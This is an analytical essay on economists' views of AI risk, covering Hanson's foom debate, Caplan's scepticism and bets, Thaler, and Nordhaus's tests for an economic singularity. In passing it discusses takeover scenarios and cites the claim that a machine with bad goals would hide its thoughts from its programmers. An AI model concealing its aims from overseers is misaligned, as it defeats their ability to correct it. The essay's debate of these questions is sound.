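Hanson allowed that a local explosion would be a good reason to start early, since nobody would get a second chance. He was puzzled that many AI safety researchers had dropped that scenario and still thought the work was urgent. *Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a discussion of the post, includes the complaint that Hanson had given his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. Some reasons to start early do not depend on an explosion. Competition between AIs protects people only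 if some of the AIs are on their side. If every company trains its systems in the same way, they may also all go wrong in the same way.

Hanson's advice to wait makes sense if human-level AI is centuries away, but not if it is a few decades away and researchers need most of that time. A dollar invested at 5% in 2014 would have been worth $1.80 in 2026, but to gain that 80 cents a funder would have given up twelve years of training researchers and trying out methods.

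### How far apart the companies are

Hanson's central prediction, that no project would leave the others far behind, has held up well so far. He noted in *Foom Update* (2022) that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. The same was true of the public models of late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Which developer leads also changes. In April, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) judged in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was materially better at some tasks than every other model, after at least ten developers had released new models in less than three months.

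Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, assumed that closed models held by American firms had a large lead in capability. So the leaders are close to one another and further ahead of everyone else.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, which public tests cannot measure. A small gap now is also little guide to what happens later if growth speeds up. A rival six months behind is a close competitor when capacity doubles every year, but would be hopelessly behind if it doubled every two weeks.

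Power could also become concentrated without a local intelligence explosion. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) warned that AI might concentrate global power in ways that undermine political institutions. A few companies or countries could concentrate power this way by growing together, even if none of them outgrew the others.

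### Modules after language models

Hanson's claim about modules has held up less well. Developers used to write separate programs for translation, conversation and programming. One language model now does all three, and it learns them together by training on a huge amount of text. Hanson's estimate of how much innovation a broad system needs assumed that somebody would have to write its specialised parts one at a time. The trained network may well contain many such parts, as he would expect, but nobody had to write them individually.

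Yudkowsky made a version of this point about AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used nothing people had worked out about the game and still became stronger than the earlier AlphaGo. Hanson replied, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), that one big advance should change his view of AI progress no more than one big earthquake changes a seismologist's view of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

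He also proposed a test. If AI advances came in unusually large jumps, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. In most disciplines, however, the number of citations per paper, divided by the average for its field and year, has much the same distribution, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit it too. He acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank in its field and not on the size of its advance, in which case every field would look alike. A commenter objected that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and that each alone added nothing to the explosion, but together they took it from zero to about 20 kilotons.

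Architecture turned out to matter more than Hanson had thought. Almost all leading language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Hanson conceded in 2022 that the new systems suggested that architecture had a substantial influence, though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. But the transformer also supports his wider argument, because competitors adopted the design after Google published it, and OpenAI used it to build some of the best-known models.

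Language models did not come from small projects either. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* compares the money going into AI with the atomic bomb project, which Niels Bohr reportedly said would require turning the whole country into a factory. That is much closer to Hanson's picture of industry than to his blacksmith. The article also describes the economist Joshua Gans's model of "artificial jagged intelligence", in which a system does very well at one task and fails at another that looks almost the same. A single general ability that rose all at once would not produce this pattern, so Hanson was at least partly right that intelligence is many abilities, though he was wrong about how people would have to build them.

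### AI that does AI research

In 2022 Hanson argued that large models had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and so did not support the idea of a local explosion. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research.

That research involves choosing experiments as well as writing code, and good choices matter because computing power is scarce. *TastyBench* describes research taste, the skill of picking the right experiment, as a multiplier on compute, since a model with good taste learns more from each run. By that reasoning, doubling what a model learns from each run would help a company as much as doubling its hardware.

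Anthropic tested a related skill with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimated that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. Models did worse than people. But an exchange with a reader of *TASTE* (2026) revealed that the researchers had discussed and adjusted their judgments, which the models had no chance to do. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed no more often than they would have by chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models have worse judgment than researchers.

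The feedback loop that Yudkowsky described has begun, although people still direct much of it. Whether it favours one project depends on who can use the models. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and rivals sell theirs, roughly as Hanson expected innovators to do. If models became twice as good at choosing experiments every three months, a company that kept its best model to itself for six months would have a fourfold advantage in that work, which would be very valuable but far from enough to outgrow the world.

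Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports a preliminary estimate by economists that the AI economy in the United States is growing by 2,000% a year, with most of the growth not showing up in GDP. That is a 21-fold increase each year, or a doubling about every twelve weeks. A project that began with a hundred-thousandth of the world's capacity and grew at that rate would match the rest of the world in under four years. The comparison is loose, because the estimate measures AI output, not power over the world, and many companies share the growth.

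Economists and AI researchers still disagree about what full automation of AI research would do, but neither of the two views described here requires a single project to outgrow the world. Anton Korinek, an economist who leads research at Anthropic, thinks such automation could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improvement seriously but does not expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

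### "In centuries"

Hanson's forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive have held up much worse than his view of competition. In 2019 he still thought it was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. After the release of GPT-3, an early large language model, he gave 2150 as his median estimate. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

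Hanson had a personal reason for caution. In 1983 he read about impressive new AI programs, left graduate school in physics and moved to Silicon Valley because he thought machines would soon exceed people at most kinds of thinking. They did not, and he came to see that demonstrations had misled people in the same way in every decade since 1950. He therefore preferred to ask experienced researchers how much progress they had seen in their own field. If twenty years of work had covered a tenth of the distance to human ability, another 180 years would remain at the same pace.

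That calculation assumes the pace stays the same and researchers know how far they have to go, and neither assumption held. Developers found they could improve many abilities at once with more data and computing power, so progress in separate fields during the twentieth century was a poor guide to what came next. Hanson also watched the share of income that goes to AI, which had long been very low. That share is a sensible measure of how much work AI already does, but it gives little warning if abilities improve faster than businesses can adopt them.

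Forecasts are now in years or decades. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, write that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. According to FutureSearch, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for general AI later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Machines do not yet match people at everything, and Hanson's thirty years will not end until the 2050s. But AI already writes most of the leading companies' code and does part of their research, which is hard to reconcile with the wait of centuries on which Hanson based his advice to put off safety research.

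## Bryan Caplan, Richard Thaler and the economists who doubted the premise

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, went further and doubted that superintelligence would arrive at all. He gave two reasons in a post at Econlib in September 2013, ten months before Bostrom's book came out.

### Caplan's two reasons

His first reason was that people learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it. He could imagine a mind smart enough to keep making itself smarter, but he saw no existing creature that did so. Adults with high IQs do not usually get smarter as they age, and neither do people who spend their lives studying intelligence. His second reason was that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. Even if smart creatures could raise their own intelligence, each gain should be smaller than the one before.

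IQ is a poor measure for Caplan's first argument because a score only ranks a person against others of the same age. Someone can keep the same IQ for thirty years and still learn to solve much harder problems. Some of Caplan's readers added that people extend their abilities with paper, computers and organisations. Another reader made the more damaging objection that people have no good way to modify their own brains, but a machine with access to its source code does. Caplan's evidence from people may therefore not apply to machines that can redesign themselves.

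Access to its own code does not guarantee that a machine can improve itself, just as a surgeon who can open a skull may not know how to make the patient more intelligent. In 2013 no one had seen a machine redesign itself into something much more intelligent, so Caplan was right that his opponents relied heavily on imagination.

A small calculation helps with the second argument. Suppose that the first improvement adds 10% to a system's original ability, and that each later one adds a fixed fraction f of the gain before it. The total gain is then

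10% / (1 − f)

If the first improvement adds 10% of the system's starting ability and each later gain is half the previous one, the system ends up 20% better than it started. If each gain is 0.9 times the previous one, its ability doubles, and at 0.99 times, it ends up eleven times as able. Shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as they do if the second improvement adds a half of 10%, the third a third of 10% and so on, although the first doubling then takes about 12,000 improvements. Caplan is surely right that growth slows down eventually, but his argument does not show whether it slows below human level or far above it.

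The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that lack support, despite the arguments of Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers. This puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad does not need to know where the limit on machine intelligence lies.

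### When to distrust a good record

Caplan attributed the dispute to the two sides' different fallback positions. Yudkowsky's was that this time is different, and his own was "I'll believe it when I see it." A reader asked whether Caplan would have said that about the first atomic bomb or fled Hiroshima.

In 2016 Caplan challenged people who fear one particular catastrophe to explain why they don't worry about the other possible ones. Yudkowsky (2016) granted that technology had long been good for people. But he argued that if telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect the trend of rising living standards to deflect it, because gravity is a deeper regularity than economic growth. He also pointed out that human brains had produced the whole record so far, so it may not predict what other kinds of minds would do, just as statistics about the billiard balls in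 one barrel may not apply to those in another.

Yudkowsky is right that a known mechanism can override a good record. But astronomers have tested the theory of gravity on countless orbits, while nobody had tested a theory of what superhuman machines do. He acknowledged that the laws governing such machines would not, and should not, feel as crisp as gravity to many people. A reader in 2016 could therefore reasonably have given weight to both the mechanism and the record.

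Yudkowsky had also asked which step of his argument Caplan denied. In *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He fully accepted instrumental convergence, including the claim that a machine with bad goals would hide its thoughts from its programmers. But he rejected a rapid gain in ability. He thought Hanson had won the debate about foom, and he wanted Yudkowsky to state a probability and a time frame. He said he would be grateful for self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before then.

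Caplan did think some AIs would plausibly be dangerous, mainly because governments would deliberately build them that way. He found this no scarier than the governments themselves. A larger role for AI even made him a little less worried, because human error and passion have played a part in nuclear politics.

A year later Caplan told the news site Vox that AI, "like domesticated animals, is designed to serve the interests of the creators", and that stories of AI turning on mankind were "just paranoid". This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Yudkowsky, because people who design a machine to serve them may still end up with one that hides its aims. The two statements are consistent only if progress is slow enough for the makers to notice and correct a mistake, so Caplan's confidence depended almost entirely on progress being slow.

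At Econlib in March 2017, the economist Scott Sumner quoted Caplan's Vox comment comparing AI in North Korean hands to North Korean missiles. Sumner replied that the threat of retaliation can deter a government but not a lone fanatic who wants to save nature by getting rid of people. He was also troubled that journalists could list many very smart people on each side. In economics, he wrote, such a split means that nobody knows enough to say who is right, and if the same was true of AI, he was very worried.

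This is a good argument against a probability near zero, but it does not support a high one. It also depends on who counts as an expert. Sumner named Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Bostrom, none of whom did AI research. In a 2015 post on Tyler Cowen's economics blog Marginal Revolution, the writer Ramez Naam had complained that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and asked what AI researchers thought. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* objected that Naam then quoted only the usual sceptics, although some leaders of the field had raised the risk.

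The economist and blogger Noah Smith (2025) wrote later, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, that what a superintelligence would do seems at first "utterly unknowable", as if ants five million years ago had tried to predict what humans would do to their anthills. He was not very afraid that it would destroy humanity. Sumner had started out similarly unsure of what a superintelligence would do, but ended up more worried.

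### Thaler on natural stupidity

Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago who won the Nobel Prize in 2017, wrote in his answer to Edge's 2015 question that he had no basis for an opinion on whether machines can think or whether their thoughts would be dangerous. He opened with a joke by his mentor, the psychologist Amos Tversky, who had said that he knew little about AI because his specialty was natural stupidity, and Thaler claimed the same specialty. He nevertheless called fears of a computer takeover "premature". He saw the Flash Crash of 2010 as a case of artificial stupidity, because badly designed trading programs had sent share prices plunging for a few minutes.

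Thaler was more disturbed that people refuse to let computers do the things computers already do better. Research pioneered by the psychologist Robyn Dawes had found that simple statistical models beat leading experts at almost any routine decision, from detecting fraud to judging how severe a tumour is.

Thaler's first example was hiring. Recruiters at his business school spent many hours interviewing students, although research showed that interviews hardly predict how well someone will do the job. A model based on relevant grades predicts performance better, and interviews can worsen the prediction by adding noise. If grades have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and an employer gives equal weight to an interview score that is unrelated to either, the combined score's correlation with performance drops to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Employers keep interviewing, he thought, because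 each believes that others may be bad at it but they are not.

The second example came from American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth it usually punts, kicking the ball far down the field so that the opponents have further to go to score. In 2006 the economist David Romer showed that teams punt much too often and should more often try for the remaining yards. Later analyses with more data confirmed this, and *The New York Times* ran a program that calculated the best choice for every fourth down. Thaler reported that coaches had not changed their habits at all, but teams now try for the yards far more often than they did in 2015.

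By 2026 there was also evidence of the opposite problem, with students handing work to a machine too readily. *Economics of Everyday Life #3* (Sheremeta, 2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 students in China for 30 months. Those who took up generative AI scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but their scores in closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The losses were concentrated among students whose homework time fell sharply while their marks rose. Students who kept working about as long as their classmates lost very little. The study measures reliance, not trust, and students who choose to use AI may differ from the others in ways that also affect their exams.

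Professionals can be more reluctant. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said in October 2026 that he would choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists, "somewhat regretfully and sadly". In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) reports that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly. Their reaction might have reminded Thaler of the recruiters who are sure of their own judgment. But Furman distinguishes whether AI could replace such staff from whether it should, since junior economists learn by doing this work. Trust evidently varies with the task and with what people stand to lose by handing it over.

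None of this bears on whether a takeover is possible. People can underuse simple models today and still build dangerous machines later. If everyone followed Thaler's advice and let computers make more decisions, a machine with bad goals would have more power.

"Premature" is also a claim about when to start work, but Thaler, like Rovelli, did not compare the time left with the time preparation would take. Suppose someone thinks dangerous machines have a 1% chance of arriving each year, which makes the average wait a century. There is still an 18% chance that they arrive within 20 years. If preparation takes 20 years, that person has a reason to start now, unless the work is very expensive or nobody can yet do it usefully. Thaler did not argue that either exception applied. He had helped design a pension plan, Save More Tomorrow, that gets workers to commit in advance to saving for a retirement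 that may be decades away.

### An A in labour economics

In January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan would grade the answers as if a student had written them.

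A low starting probability is reasonable when a forecaster knows many comparable cases and little about the current one. But as a reader of the post pointed out, someone who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters. The forecaster also has to decide in advance what evidence would make a case an exception.

Within three months, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Bayes' theorem can illustrate why one exam could change his mind so much. The calculation uses his 5% as the starting probability that AI is an exception, and assumes that an A so soon was 40% likely if it is and 2% likely if it is not. The result then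 multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to about 51%.

GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written, but only 3 out of 10 on a basic problem about the supply of car mechanics. Without the two recall questions it would have scored 66%, still above the 60% that Caplan required for an A. Barnett graded the exam independently in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also found that it earned an A, though not by a huge margin.

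Caplan first suspected that his published answers were in the training data, so he tried an exam for a different course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 74 points out of 90, where 50 were enough for an A. He quoted the Bible's story of Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

Another economist's exam gave a very different result the same month. Landsburg (2023), in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, gave the model nine questions from his recent finals at the University of Rochester, and it scored 4 out of 90. Observation is a good standard, but in 2023 the results varied so much between exams that both sceptics and enthusiasts could find one to support their view.

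Caplan did not concede the bet. He gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, which is about what the terms imply if an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam. In July 2023 he wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". The bet formally stays open until January 2029.

### From exams to open problems

In 2026 AI began to settle famous questions that, unlike those on an undergraduate exam, had no known answers. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) describes fear, dread and excitement among mathematicians after AI tools proved a long list of open conjectures. The most prominent was the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. He quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who thought most of his colleagues were feeling grief. In October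 OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

These results count heavily against Caplan by his own standard. In 2013 he could say that nobody had observed anything like superhuman general intellect in a machine, and the best evidence for it was a chess program. People can now observe machines solving problems that the best human minds had failed to solve for decades. In mathematics, the levelling off he expected did not happen below the top of human ability.

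They do not yet amount to superintelligence, because mathematics is only one field. It also suits machines, since a computer can check a proof step by step and a system can practise with feedback that is never wrong. Advice to a president has no such check. Yet Furman believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI companies are heading for superintelligence and thinks they may be building "distorted intelligence" instead. But in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, collected by Gans (2026), he considers it obvious that current models do things that conflict with human objectives, which counts against comparing AI to domesticated animals.

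### What Caplan's bets can settle

Caplan has changed his mind much more about AI's capabilities than about its effects on the world. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. The table lists his bets and the probability of losing at which each would be fair. If Caplan thinks his chance of losing is lower than that, he expects to profit. For the two bets on the end of the world, the calculation assumes he could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation.

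| Opponent | Caplan loses if | Deadline | Fair at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | AI ends the world | Start of 2030 | 35% |
| Barnett, 2023 | AI gets an A on five of six exams | January 2029 | 50% |
| Barnett, 2023 | World output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in one year | Start of 2043 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | World output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 17% |
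| Greg Colburn, 2026 | AI ends the world | Start of 2030 | 46% |

Caplan argued that hundreds of real-world bottlenecks would limit growth. He asked how output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade, and he expected regulation to slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. The argument is plausible, but Barnett needs growth of only 30% to win, and Karnofsky needs an average of only 7.2% a year for twenty years. Many people share Caplan's expectation. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor also compare AI to nuclear power in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis 2026) cites a spring 2026 survey in which about 80% of economists, and a similar share of AI experts, thought the world at the end of 2030 would look a lot like that of 2026.

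The bets on extinction reveal much less. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around in 2030. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Even someone who put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 30% could have taken Caplan's side, so winning would not show that the worry was "fanciful", as he called it. Yudkowsky's side is no more informative, because he explained in a comment that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going. Caplan had won all of his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two large ones in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo.

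Caplan still scoffs at the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, so he made a bet with Colburn that doubles his money in under four years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) grants that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, and that pessimists should now consider his defeat more foreseeable. But "I'll believe it when I see it" cannot work as a rule for forecasting extinction, because nobody would be left to see it.

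Caplan also thinks that pessimists who meant what they say would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. Cowen has challenged them to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the advice he has heard from them was mostly to buy, including shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. The pessimists expect AI to become extremely powerful first and perhaps fatal later. An optimist who expects powerful AI but not the fatal outcome would buy the same shares, so a portfolio can show that someone expects powerful AI but not whether they expect to survive it.

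## William Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Unlike Caplan, who wanted to see an intelligence explosion before he believed in one, Nordhaus looked for early signs that one was coming. He looked for them in ordinary statistics on productivity, income and investment, and hoped that economists would track these signs over time.

For Nordhaus, an economic singularity happens when advances in computing and AI cross some boundary, after which economic growth accelerates sharply and keeps accelerating. He dates it from when growth passes 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Nordhaus circulated a first draft of his paper in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in an economics journal in 2021, three years after he won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change. He concluded that "the Singularity is not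 near", a play on the title of a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The tests described here come from the 2017 version.

### Bits and everything else

Between 1940 and 2014 the cost of a standard computation fell by about half every year, and computer scientists who predicted a singularity often started from trends like this. Nordhaus objected that one cannot infer anything about the whole economy from such a trend alone. People cannot eat what their phones produce, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Cheap computing can therefore transform the economy only if people can use it in place of these other inputs.

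Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, firms raise their use of computing relative to labour by about 12.5%. That more than makes up for the lower price, so computing takes a growing share of their costs. With an elasticity of 0.5, they raise it by only about 5%, and its share shrinks. If the elasticity stays below one, computing can keep improving indefinitely while its share of costs continues to fall.

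### Baumol's cost disease

Nordhaus first applied this reasoning to what households buy. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol studied the performing arts, where productivity hardly rises. Four musicians need as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with wages in industries that have become far more productive. Live music therefore becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying it anyway, such industries take a growing share of spending and lower the average growth rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

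Nordhaus imagined an economy with two products, information and handicrafts. Productivity rises quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, spending shifts to handicrafts and overall growth falls towards the handicraft rate. If it is above one, spending shifts to information and growth speeds up, which he called Baumol's "growth euphoria". Even then, total growth can never exceed growth in the information sector, so shifts in household spending alone cannot produce a singularity.

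The shift is also slow. The ratio of the two spending shares changes each year by

(elasticity − 1) × (difference in productivity growth)

With an elasticity of 1.25 and a difference of 10 percentage points, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. If computers start at 2.0% of spending, their share would reach 2.6% after a decade, which is almost exactly what happened in the United States after 2000. The increase in share adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth.

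Nordhaus then looked at up to 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Over the whole period, the categories whose relative prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. He estimated that this had slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 points a year, so the economy showed mild signs of the disease and none of euphoria. His estimate for 1990 to 2013 has the opposite sign but is too imprecise to rule out chance. The long-run pattern may therefore be a poor guide to how people spend on digital goods.

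### How growth could run away

A singularity is possible on the production side, because firms can use computers to make more computers. Nordhaus put all of production into one equation:

output growth = α × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. In a competitive economy, α equals capital's share of national income, and workers receive the rest.

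Suppose the workforce is constant and the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year. If α is one third and the capital stock grows by 5% a year, output grows by a third of 15%, or 5%. If α is 80% and capital grows by 15%, output grows by 80% of 25%, or 20%. Because people save part of what they produce, capital also grows faster when output does.

What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ:

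α / (1 − α) = constant × (effective capital / labour)^((σ − 1) / σ)

- If σ is below one, α falls towards zero as effective capital grows. Growth slows until output grows no faster than the workforce, and output per person stops rising.
- If σ is exactly one, α does not change and growth settles at a constant rate.
- If σ is above one, α rises towards one. Output then becomes proportional to effective capital, so each machine produces 10% more every year, and people invest part of the extra output in still more machines. The growth rate itself keeps rising without limit.

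Nordhaus found the last result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was correct and would not take millennia to appear. With a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital productivity rising by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

Wages took off too, and by year 80 they were rising by 200% a year. They rose even as workers' share of income shrank toward zero, because output grew faster than that share shrank. In this model wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, so with an elasticity (σ) of 1.25 they rise by 16% when output per worker rises by 20%.

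The timing depends heavily on σ. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share passes about 80%. The table shows how much effective capital per worker must grow to raise that share from one third to 80%, and how long this takes at 15% growth a year.

| Elasticity | Growth needed | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Impossible | Never |
| 1.1 | 8.6 billion-fold | 164 |
| 1.25 | 33,000-fold | 74 |
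| 1.5 | 512-fold | 45 |
| 2 | 64-fold | 30 |

At 5% a year instead of 15%, the wait with an elasticity of 1.25 would be 213 years.

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but that they would not greatly accelerate productivity. Nordhaus thought that if computers could do all that, they probably would greatly accelerate productivity.

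### Six tests and their results

Nordhaus based six tests on the model. The table lists them for the United States and, where the result was positive, gives the time he calculated until a singularity.

| Test | What the data showed | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Estimates on both sides of one | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peak in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | |
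| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Slight fall | Negative | |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property up from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the IT industry | No broad acceleration | Negative | |

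The first test matters most, but Nordhaus wrote that the data on it "speak softly if at all". Earlier studies that he reviewed put the elasticity between about 0.7 and 1.25. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if it had steadily favoured one of them. In the table above, elasticities in this range give waiting times from "never" to 74 years.

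For the third test he extended the recent rise in capital's share of income in a straight line. The share was about 40% in 2015, and at 0.47 percentage points a year it would reach 80% around 2100. He called such projections primitive and useful mainly for perspective. He also warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise.

The fifth result is also mixed. Intellectual property grew as a share of the capital stock, while the share of computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

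With the sixth test, Nordhaus answered an objection by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that businesses buy most information technology, so unmeasured improvements in it should show up as higher productivity in the industries that use it. If airlines got much better software and statisticians failed to notice, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs. But productivity growth was exceptional only in computers and electronics, at 7.6% a year from 1987 to 2014.

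This leaves the technology that consumers buy directly, which is about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that statisticians underestimated productivity growth there by 10 percentage points a year, surely an upper bound, and calculated that measured overall growth would be 0.025 points too low. The correct product is 0.25 points, which would be a noticeable part of the missing productivity growth but far too little to hide a singularity.

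### How much warning to expect

The clearest weakness of the tests is that they use data from before the event they are supposed to predict. Under Nordhaus's own model, anyone who watched the statistics would have decades to prepare. A rough calculation with its equations, starting from a capital share of one third and growth of 5%, gives growth of about 8% after 20 years, 13% after 40 and 20% after 54.

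But the warning is gradual because the model keeps the elasticity constant. Machines that could do everything a worker does would substitute for workers far more easily than the machines in Nordhaus's data, so the elasticity might jump. Nineteenth-century data on how easily engines could replace horses on farms would have been little help in understanding the tractor. If the elasticity did jump, sudden acceleration could follow a century of slow change.

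Extending the two positive trends in a straight line has a similar problem, because it assumes the trends will continue, and people who predict a singularity expect them to change. The figure of "more than 100 years" is correct if the trends continue, but it is poor evidence about whether they will.

In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published article, one commenter objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-run data and built strong opinions about technology into his model. The researcher David Roodman had instead fitted a curve to the long history of economic output, with few assumptions about what drives growth. The commenter also thought that once growth slows, it tends to stay slow for a while, and that past accelerations may have depended on population growth, which is unlikely to return. Based on this kind of economic evidence,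 the commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably under 50%, but added that even a singularity a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

The tests also miss the mechanism Good and Bostrom had in mind, in which inventions speed up further invention. Nordhaus mentions growth models with this feature but sets them aside because productivity had not accelerated and because the models leave out diminishing returns to research. His singularity comes from replacing workers with capital. A laboratory could automate its own research long before it had much effect on national income, and if the takeoff lasted only days, it would show up in annual statistics only after it was over.

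A technology can also be dangerous without first speeding up economic growth. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power without any visible effect on productivity. Someone can therefore accept all six results and still think the control problem is urgent.

### From one pilot to none

An early reader told Nordhaus that machines already flew and calculated without making people obsolete, and that businesses take decades to learn to use a new technology. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, while a singularity would replace human intelligence, the one thing that makes human labour unique. For example, productivity per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none.

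He also considered the argument that innovation creates new tasks for people as fast as machines take over old ones, so that by the time AI has mastered every job of 2016, the economy will need people for other jobs. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo had modeled this race. Nordhaus thought their model left out the central feature of a singularity, because superintelligent machines would automate tasks themselves and could therefore automate new ones faster than anyone invented them. He admitted that this was highly speculative.

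Such machines would affect skilled and unskilled workers differently. In the nineteenth century, employers paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, until calculating machines ended the demand for them. If computers likewise became perfect substitutes for unskilled workers, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of computers, while skilled wages soared. If computers replaced skilled workers instead, doctors and professors would compete for simple jobs, and Nordhaus noted that pay would then be more equal.

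Nordhaus expected average incomes to grow ever faster in either case, as long as people or their governments owned the machines. Who would receive the money was a political question. He thought this future was far off and would "flash warning signals". Expecting such warnings assumes that change would be gradual, as it is in his model.

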